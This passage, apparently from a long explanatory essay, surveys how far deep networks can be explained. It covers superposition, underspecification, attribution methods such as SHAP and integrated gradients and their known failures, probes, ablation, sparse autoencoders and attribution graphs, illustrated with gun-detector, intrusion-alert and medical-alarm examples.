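A simple calculation shows the effect of zeroing. For a toy network without zeroing and with equally important features, Elhage and colleagues give a loss that works out at 1 for each feature left out, plus the squared overlap of every pair, counted in both directions. Leaving out C therefore gives a loss of 1. The triangle gives 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and shortening the arrows reduces this to 1 at best, so superposition offers no advantage. With zeroing, all the interference disappears as long as only one feature is active. The triangle's loss is then 0, while leaving out C still gives a loss of 1.

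The toy networks they trained behaved this way. One had five features of different importance to represent in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

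### How superposition scales

In larger layers, any two features can interfere with each other much less. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. Random overlaps partly cancel, so ten other active features would disturb a read-out by about 0.1, and 250 would disturb it by about 0.5. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has units, as long as only a few are active at once.

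Which features a network represents depends partly on how common they are. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that toy networks trained on 1,000-dimensional data tended to represent more frequent features better, and that they represented most features either almost fully or hardly at all. If real detectors behave the same way, the features of a rare danger are the most likely to be missing, unless engineers give them more weight in training.

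Training also seems to limit interference between features. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that often occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. The worst interference should then affect unusual combinations of features, which are also the least likely to appear in a test set.

These results come from very small networks and artificial data. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks, and they suspect that some of the neat geometry is specific to their model. Polysemantic units in real networks fit the theory but might have another cause. Researchers have since developed methods that separate overlapping features by working with directions instead of single units.

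### Interactions and features without names

Even a complete list of features would not explain a verdict, because the effect of one feature can depend on another. One of Søgaard's decision trees gives a 1 to red cylinders and blue boxes and a 0 to blue cylinders and red boxes. Two units can do the same. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let c be 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box:

output = max(0, r + c − 1) + max(0, 1 − r − c)

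Changing the colour from blue to red raises the output for a cylinder from 0 to 1 and lowers it for a box from 1 to 0, so redness has no fixed effect on the output. Here anyone can work through all four cases, which supports Søgaard's view that nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model opaque. But each unit of this type is either zero or active, so 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Within one pattern, the number z behind the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights can change from one pattern to another, so what an engineer learns about one image may not hold for the next.

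The features may also have no human names, because training does not reward a network for using concepts that people have. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features as properties that people understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might discover a chemical structure that no chemist has described. Søgaard replies to such worries that scientists routinely use invented quantities, and that a small model containing one stays readable. That is true of mass because its formula is short, but a quantity that combines thousands of pixels has no short formula.

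Blends are a simpler case. When two features always occurred together and a toy network had room for only one, it stored their sum. Suppose every gun in a detector's training images is in someone's hand, and the network stores "gun plus gripping hand" as one feature. A gripping hand without a gun would then produce half the full reading. The position of a student's hand could raise a gun score in this way, though nobody outside Omnilert can say whether its network contains such a blend. An engineer who found the feature might label it "gun", since it responds strongly to every gun in the training set.

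### Equal accuracy, different cues

People can't read a deep network's mechanism, and this matters more because a good test score doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is good. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test cases drawn from the same source as the training data.

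They introduce the problem with an epidemic forecast. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. In the standard model, however, about 30 per cent of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair, and under 5 per cent with the second. Because both pairs fit the early data equally well, the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

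The same thing happens with deep networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed for the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results followed a bell curve, most copies scored between about 15 and 25 per cent. The researchers found no clear relationship between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary test score would not have helped to find one that handled corrupted photographs well.

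Pixelation at that strength is an artificial test, and these networks are old. The researchers also tried a larger network with much more training data, which averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated images with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Scale made the network far more robust to pixelation and its copies more alike. On images with altered contrast, however, the larger network's copies varied more than the smaller one's, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 0.8 points.

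D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUROCs varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The researchers also compared the calibration of two copies and found it nearly identical for the four familiar cameras but markedly different for the new one. In a clinic with the new camera, the same threshold could therefore correspond to a different probability of disease for each copy, even though the original test results did not distinguish them.

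These experiments show that copies diverge but not which cues they rely on. To examine the cues, the researchers trained copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to rate how similar two sentences are. The copies' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether a copy rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some copies, the gap between the two ratings correlated at 0.7 with the actual share of women in each profession, while in others the correlation was only 0.3. Copies that relied heavily on gender were hardly more accurate than the others, so the task did not require that cue.

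Underspecification is different from a cue that improves accuracy on the training data, such as a surgeon's ink mark around a suspicious mole, which any well-trained network will tend to use. With underspecification, the training data are consistent with a sound mechanism but also with others. Engineers can look for the problem by training several copies of the network and testing them under changed conditions, since a single copy can't show how much the results vary.

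D'Amour and colleagues also examined an alarm that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 American patients. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests, which most patients have routinely in the morning. Patients who need closer monitoring often have extra tests at other times, so the time of a test reflects how worried the staff are as well as the state of the kidneys. The researchers trained 15 versions with very similar overall performance and concluded that underspecification makes it unclear how much such a model relies on physiology and how much on hospital routine. A version that relies on routine might fail when a hospital changes the times of its ward rounds.

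An alarm's test results apply only to the network weights that were tested. If the maker retrains the network, the new version may make different mistakes even if its reported accuracy is the same. This is consistent with Kohane's view that good error rates are enough, provided that somebody measured those rates under the conditions of use.

### Are human experts any easier to inspect?

Doctors and security guards also reach verdicts by processes that nobody can follow. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, he suspects that they influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did, because people's reports of their own reasons are often unreliable. She may also have forgotten the patients who led her to make the association. Humans are therefore both inference-opaque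 and training-opaque. Søgaard concludes that they are in practice more opaque than networks, whose computations anyone with access could print out.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about access. Investigators can also thin the eyebrows in Eric's photograph, run the network again and compare the scores, whereas Mary can't examine Eric again as if she had never met him.

But people can have good grounds for relying on experts without seeing inside their brains. When a radiologist points to a patch on a scan, a colleague can look at it and disagree. The patch can be a good reason for the diagnosis even if something else prompted the radiologist to make it, because the reason concerns the patient and not the radiologist's mind. A colleague who is shown only an activation of 0.5 in an unlabeled unit of a network has nothing to check.

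People also know a good deal about how other people fail. A hospital expects a tired doctor to make more mistakes and can plan for it. D'Amour and colleagues note that many image networks fail under changes that humans do not find challenging, so an evaluator's sense of which cases are hard is a poor guide to where a network will fail. A network's errors can also spread more widely, because every site that installs it gets the same weights and the same bias. Mary's bias affects her own patients, and a second doctor with a different history may not share it.

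Søgaard argues that opacity matters in practice only if there is a transparent alternative, and he compares networks with humans because networks often replace humans. But an alarm network may replace a simple rule instead. For example, a hospital may use a network that warns of sepsis in place of a fixed limit on blood pressure, which a nurse can read off a chart. The hospital's alternative is then a transparent rule, so the opacity of doctors' reasoning is irrelevant.

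## Explaining one alarm by its inputs

Omnilert blamed the crisp-bag alert on lighting and image quality, while Maryland's inspector general pointed to the student's hand. Attribution methods seem to offer a way to settle such disputes. An attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to one output, and for images, software usually displays these scores as a heat map over the picture. If the map highlighted the glare on the bag but not the hand, the company's account would seem more likely. How much more likely depends on the map's faithfulness, which is how well it describes what produced the output.

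### Four ways to compute an attribution

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's score changes when one input changes slightly. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.02, raising its brightness by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.002. Gradients are quick to compute because training already uses the same kind of calculation.

Gradients fail to credit inputs where the score is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, x, and a score of 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the score.

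Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no evidence, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i between x′ and x

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. This property is called completeness.

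The choice of baseline can hide evidence. A pixel identical to the baseline has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. If the baseline is a black image, the pure black pixels of a pistol have zero attribution for a gun alarm.

LIME, the method of *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no access to the network's weights. It divides an image into patches, covers a random selection with their average colour, and records the network's score for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the patches to these scores, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. Each patch's weight in the sum is its attribution. Because the selection is random, two runs on the same image can give different attributions. *LIMEtree* (2020) adds that fixing the random seed makes them repeatable but "only provides an illusion of stability".

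Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among players. Here the inputs are the players. Let v(S) be the network's score when only the inputs in the set S are switched on. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the amount by which switching on input i changes the score. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of switching on an input, over every order in which someone could switch them all on.

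Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only one additive attribution method meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the score, an absent input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the network changes so that the input contributes at least as much with every combination of the other inputs. Their method, SHAP, estimates these attributions because computing them exactly means evaluating every set of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each additional input.

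Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen what replaces an omitted input, because a network can't run without it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several choices in use, such as averaging over other cases or inserting a baseline value, and they lead to different Shapley values for the same verdict. Integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

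### Two alarms with the same explanation

Suppose two intrusion alarms use the same two signs, a login from a new country and an unusually large download. The either-sign alarm scores 1 if at least one sign is present, and the both-signs alarm scores 1 only if both are. One night both signs appear and both alarms go off. With two inputs, there are only two orders to average over.

| | Either-sign alarm | Both-signs alarm |
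|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the login first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Effect of adding the login second | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Shapley value of the login | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score without the download | 1 | 0 |

The download also gets 0.5 in both systems, so a security analyst would see identical explanations. But if the download turns out to be a scheduled backup, the either-sign alarm is still justified and the both-signs alarm is not. To decide what to do, the analyst needs to know which rule the system uses, which the attribution doesn't show.

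Integrated gradients also give each sign 0.5 in both alarms if the rules are written as smooth functions, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for the either-sign alarm and x₁x₂ for the both-signs alarm, and the baseline is zero. Plain gradients do distinguish the alarms, giving each sign 0 in the either-sign alarm and 1 in the both-signs alarm, but an analyst could easily read two zeros as meaning that neither sign mattered. LIME's scores depend on how it weights the altered copies. If a copy counts half as much for each sign removed, each sign gets about 0.33 in the either-sign alarm and 0.67 in the both-signs alarm. If all copies count equally, each sign gets 0.5 in both.

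Here the analyst could remove each sign in turn and look at the score. Two inputs allow only four combinations, but 20 allow about a million, so people who work with larger systems want a summary. Any summary with one number per input must leave out most of the interactions between inputs.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels. They then compared the resulting maps with those of properly trained networks.

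Plain gradient maps changed when layers of the network were randomized. So did maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas where a late layer's activations raise the score. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without any training. A sharp outline of a pistol on such a map may therefore show only that the photograph contains a pistol.

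After several blocks of layers were randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, even though the ranking of its signed attributions no longer correlated with the original. The shape remains visible because the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline. Someone judging the map by eye could therefore mistake a randomized network for a trained one.

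*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original sanity checks depend on the images. In a photograph of a single bird, a sound method and an edge detector will both outline the bird. When the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original checks may therefore have ruled out guided backpropagation too broadly. Passing is not strong evidence that a method is sound, either, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

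### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the score up or down.

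The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One network used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether a risk-scoring program would rate them likely to reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for some defendants. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored individual pixels.

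Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. For the either-sign alarm, a gradient of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5 are both correct. The gradient measures the effect of slightly changing a sign, and the Shapley value measures the average effect of removing it. But users rarely seem to choose a method based on what they need to know. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations in an online study, in 86 per cent of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

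*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement would no longer be independent evidence that an explanation is right if engineers trained for it. Agreement is weak evidence even without such training. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly about the two intrusion alarms, yet neither shows how the alarms differ.

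The network itself can also make a ranking unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate networks can rely on either one. If retraining switches the network from one input to the other, a ranking that stays the same can't be faithful to both versions. The kidney-injury alarm that D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 times could have this problem, since the time of a blood test and the patient's condition are related.

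### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that applies to a single fixed network. Suppose heart rate is an alarm's only input, and the alarm scores 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 for the current patient. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.8, the difference between the two scores. But the score could still be rising at the patient's current heart rate, or it could have peaked at a lower one and be falling. The attribution is 0.8 in both cases, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether a slightly faster heartbeat would raise or lower the score.

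The theorem extends this to many inputs. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether a network responds to a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Sensitivity is then the probability of detecting a network that responds to it, and specificity the probability of clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the worst possible network. Under the theorem's conditions,

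sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for any way of reading the attribution. Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution also gives a total of 1.

The theorem requires three conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about, as a black image normally does.
- The possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the current input with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere.

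Networks with max(0, …) units meet the last condition if they are reasonably large. The proof keeps the score unchanged near the current input and changes it farther from that input until the attribution reaches any chosen value. The result does not apply to linear models, and plain gradients can answer questions about sufficiently small changes to the input.

This worst-case result shows that misleading networks exist, but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they tested whether explanations could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the score, and if the score was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method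 was close to chance on images. The image tests are weaker evidence about whether a heat map can pick out the right part of a picture, because they treated each pixel as a separate input, while people read heat maps by region.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the network directly. For a ten-pixel watermark and a score that cannot change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a meaningful response with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false positives. That is a lot of evaluations for one question, but this level of accuracy is guaranteed. Formally verified explanations replace such sampling with a proof.

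### Scoring explanations of intrusion alerts

Security analysts need explanations because intrusion-detection software produces far more alerts than they can investigate. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) used 60 days of alerts from Tallinn University of Technology to train a network that separates important alerts from irrelevant ones. It made 15 errors on a test set of 4,000 alerts, about half of them important. The researchers then scored four explanation methods, including DeepLIFT, on 2,000 alerts. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs.

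| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change when the input barely changes (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' choice (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

To measure faithfulness, they replaced random groups of inputs with baseline values and correlated the fall in the score with the group's total attribution. DeepLIFT led by a wide margin on this measure. But Sundararajan and colleagues had shown that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that give identical outputs for every input, which is a weakness in a method meant to explain the output.

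The last column compares each method's top inputs with five that the university's analysts considered important. Kalakoti and colleagues call this reliability, but it measures whether an explanation matches what experts expect. If the network had learned a shortcut, an explanation that correctly revealed it would score lower than one that wrongly showed the network relying on the analysts' five inputs.

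The faithfulness scores also depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a removed input. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar measure for images called deletion, which replaces the pixels with the highest attributions first and records how quickly the model's score falls. In tests of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, the ranking of the methods changed with the choice of replacement, such as black pixels, noise or a local average.

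Even with a linear score, which input looks more important can depend on how the inputs are changed. If the score is 2a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 1, setting a to zero lowers it by 0.2 and setting b to zero lowers it by 1, so b looks more important. But the same amount of noise changes the score twice as much when added to a as when added to b, which makes a look more important. Picard and colleagues proved that integrated gradients are optimal for linear models under the zero baseline, while plain gradients are optimal under uniform noise.

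A related measure, insertion, starts from a blank or noisy image and adds the important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80 per cent of its score came from images unlike anything in the training data. None of the existing baselines tested removed the information without making the image unnatural. DeepLIFT may well be the best method for the Tallinn network, but its lead might shrink or disappear with a different baseline.

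### Using heat maps to find misses

All these methods can also explain why a network did not raise an alarm. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such explanations to look for surface defects missed by networks that inspect electrical parts. When a network reports no defect, the method computes a Grad-CAM map for "defect", another for "no defect", and a third map with FullGrad. FullGrad combines information from all the layers and tends to highlight whatever stands out from the background, regardless of the network's output.

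If the FullGrad map overlaps more with the "defect" map than with the "no defect" map, the network may have detected signs of a defect but still classified the part as good. The researchers measured overlap as the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights, and flagged a part if the difference between the two overlaps exceeded 0.2. In a stronger version, they first altered the image slightly to raise the defect score. The table gives their results for two networks on a test set with 110 defective parts and 894 good ones. The last column is calculated from their counts.

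| Network and check | Misses caught | Good parts flagged | Good parts flagged per miss caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, low confidence | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 | 6.5 |
| Basic, heat maps | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 6.4 |
| Basic, heat maps of altered images | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 27.5 |
| Enhanced, heat maps | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 | 11.8 |
| Enhanced, heat maps of altered images | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 | 45.1 |

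Catching ten of 19 misses would benefit a factory whenever a missed defect costs more than about six unnecessary second inspections. The method caught all 14, but it also flagged 72 per cent of the good parts. Flagging 72 per cent of the parts at random would catch about ten of the 14.

Dong and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that confidence cannot reveal errors in the way that heat maps can. They flagged parts whose verdict had a confidence below 0.95, which caught few misses but also flagged few good parts. The number of good parts flagged per miss caught was practically the same as for heat maps. A higher cut-off might have caught ten misses at a similar ratio, and only a comparison at equal numbers of flagged parts could show which check is better.

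### Finding a bad reason and ruling one out

Attributions are more reliable when they expose a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing to be detected. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier deliberately trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. LIME's explanation of a husky misclassified as a wolf highlighted the snow. Fewer than half of the people in the experiment had mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing any explanations.

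*LIMEtree* identifies a weakness in this demonstration. LIME covers each patch with that patch's average colour, which for snow is off-white, so covered snow still looks like snow. The conclusion is safe because the researchers had planted the cue and confirmed its effect with the 60 photographs. With a real alarm, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a suspicious heat map is only a reason to investigate further. Background can also be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients highlighted part of a leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and a leaf is a reasonable clue that the subject is a butterfly.

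An engineer can check whether the part of the image highlighted by a heat map mattered by editing that part and running the network again. A large fall in the score would show that it did, even if the heat map was unfaithful in other ways.

Although an attribution map can expose a bad reason for an alarm, a reassuring map cannot rule one out. Suppose one detector raises an alarm for either a gun or a gripping hand, and another only for a gun in a gripping hand. On a photograph of an armed person, both give Shapley values of 0.5 to the gun and 0.5 to the hand. The maps look equally sensible, but only the first detector will also flag a student holding a bag of crisps.

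Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue the opposite in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, that some faults show up in a network's sensitivities but not in its test results. They construct two models that differ only in the weight on one input, which is zero in every test case. The models give identical outputs on the test data, so no measure of accuracy or calibration can distinguish them. When that input is nonzero in use, one of the models starts making mistakes. Comparing its gradient with that of a sound model would reveal the extra weight beforehand. The researchers present this as a proof that such pairs exist and do not claim that deployed models usually contain such an input.

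The example depends on using the gradient. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give the dormant input an attribution of zero in every test case, because the input never differs from the baseline. If the dormant input, v, affects the score only through a unit that computes max(0, v − 0.5), the gradient is also zero until v exceeds 0.5. An engineer could then study the heat map of every past alarm without finding the fault, because the fault contributed nothing to any of those alarms.

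## Examining the network's internal features and circuits

Attributions relate a network's score to its inputs but don't show the computation in between. Anyone with access to the weights can also record the network's intermediate activations, look for recognisable properties in them, and change them while the network runs. Most recent experiments of this kind use language models, so applying their findings to gun detectors and sepsis alarms relies partly on analogy.

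### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a gun detector represents gripping hands. She runs it on 1,000 photographs labelled "gripping" or "not gripping" and records one layer's activations for each. Keeping the detector's weights fixed, she then trains a probe that computes a weighted sum of these activations, adds an offset, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are accurate on photographs she left out of the training, the layer contains information that distinguishes the two groups and that a weighted sum can extract. That information may be about something other than hands, such as daylight if most of the "gripping" photographs were taken outdoors.

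A probe finds a correlation between activations and labels, so even one that reads the right property doesn't show that the network uses it. In the two-unit layer where feature A produced the activations (0.6, 0.8) and feature B produced (0.8, −0.6), a probe with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 reads A perfectly. But if the only unit in the next layer has weights of 0.8 and −0.6, A adds 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 to that unit's input and can't affect the output.

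### Changing activations

To find out whether a property affects the output, researchers have to change it inside the network. One way is ablation, which removes part of the activations. In the example, the activations are (1.4, 0.2) when A and B are both present. Subtracting the part along A leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is B alone, and the rest of the network then runs as usual on the edited activations. Another way is patching, which inserts activations recorded from one input into a run on a different input. Both methods compare two runs that differ only in the edit, so any change in the output is caused by the edit.

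For a photograph of an armed person, the detector that raises an alarm for either a gun or a gripping hand had the same Shapley values as the detector that requires both. Editing the features distinguishes the two detectors, because suppressing only the gun feature or only the hand feature stops the alarm in the detector that requires both but not in the other.

| Photograph and edit | Either is enough | Both required |
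|---|---|---|
| Armed person, gun feature removed | Alarm | No alarm |
| Armed person, hand feature removed | Alarm | No alarm |
| Armed person, both features removed | No alarm | No alarm |
| Empty corridor, hand feature inserted | Alarm | No alarm |

The table also shows how ablation can mislead. A researcher who removed one feature at a time from the first detector would see no change and might conclude that neither feature matters. When an ablation has no effect, the network can do without that feature on that input, perhaps because another feature can replace it.

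An edit can also produce activations that no real input would. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over edits that may activate dormant pathways, which play no role in the network's normal operation. The effect of such an edit is real, but it may not explain the network's ordinary behaviour. Defenders of the disputed method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network.

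### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only properties that somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes in the activations a of one layer and converts them to a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero. It then tries to rebuild a from that list. A common version of the training minimises

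(distance between a and the rebuilt a)² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is a set of directions that may undo superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units. People or language models then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

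The directions the autoencoder finds depend on its penalty as well as on the network. In the earlier example of three features sharing two units, A and B at full strength together produced the activations (0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding these from A and B gives a penalty of 2λ. Using a single extra feature that points at (0.5, 0.87) gives a penalty of only λ, because that arrow also has a length of 1. If A is a gun, B is a gripping hand and the two usually appear together, training will tend to favour one "gun in hand" feature, even though the network stores them separately. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the detector itself combines the two.

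Nobody has a list of the concepts a network uses, so researchers cannot check the features directly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether the features help with probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. Ordinary probes used the activations at the last word or word fragment of each text. Autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

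For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from the same five plus the autoencoder probes. This imitates the choice of an engineer who can't see the test results in advance. The autoencoder probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average AUROC on the test data. They also didn't improve results on average when there were few training examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other, as is normal for alarms. When labels were randomly flipped, they did no better than plain logistic regression, the kind of probe described above. In eight tasks with altered test data, such as sentences in another language, they often did worse.

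Feature labels did help explain one failure. A probe trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences used eight features, one of them labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the feature labelled as mentions of living rooms raised the AUROC on the altered sentences by 0.024. But the researchers found that simple methods without autoencoders could also expose spurious cues and bad labels in their datasets. They don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. Still, the plain probe is the better default for detecting a property that someone can already name and label.

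### Tracing how a model reached one answer

A list of features doesn't show how they interact. Attribution graphs are meant to show this for one input at a time. The best-known examples are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic.

*Circuit Tracing* sets out the method. Researchers first train a replacement model to imitate parts of the original using more readable features. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers give the replacement model a prompt and choose one word of the answer. Software then calculates how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to that word, and removes the weak links. Finally, the researchers group features with related meanings by hand, which produces a diagram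 that runs from the words of the prompt through intermediate concepts to the answer.

One of their prompts describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt asks which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model's most likely answer was visual disturbances. This is a sensible answer because the case suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that can affect eyesight, although the word "preeclampsia" was not in the prompt.

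The graph contained features that respond to preeclampsia in other texts, such as those that name the disease. The pregnancy features contributed most to these preeclampsia features, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features in turn contributed to features for visual problems and for protein in the urine, the model's other likely answer. A weaker branch represented disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder. The researchers hypothesized from the graph that the model reached its answer through an unstated diagnosis.

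To test it, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for its symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good causal evidence for this prompt. If the edit had merely damaged the model, the new answer would probably have been arbitrary, but it fitted the other diagnosis in the graph. The researchers had also finalized their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

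The two observations are not equally strong evidence. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their technique guarantees a match between the graph's predictions and an edit's effects on features in layers before the point of intervention, so agreement there doesn't show that the graph is correct. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

Other cases were less clear. For a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its graph included features for both heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Asking about chest pain is an excellent way to tell the two apart, but the researchers couldn't determine from the graph whether the model was comparing them.

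### How much the graphs leave out

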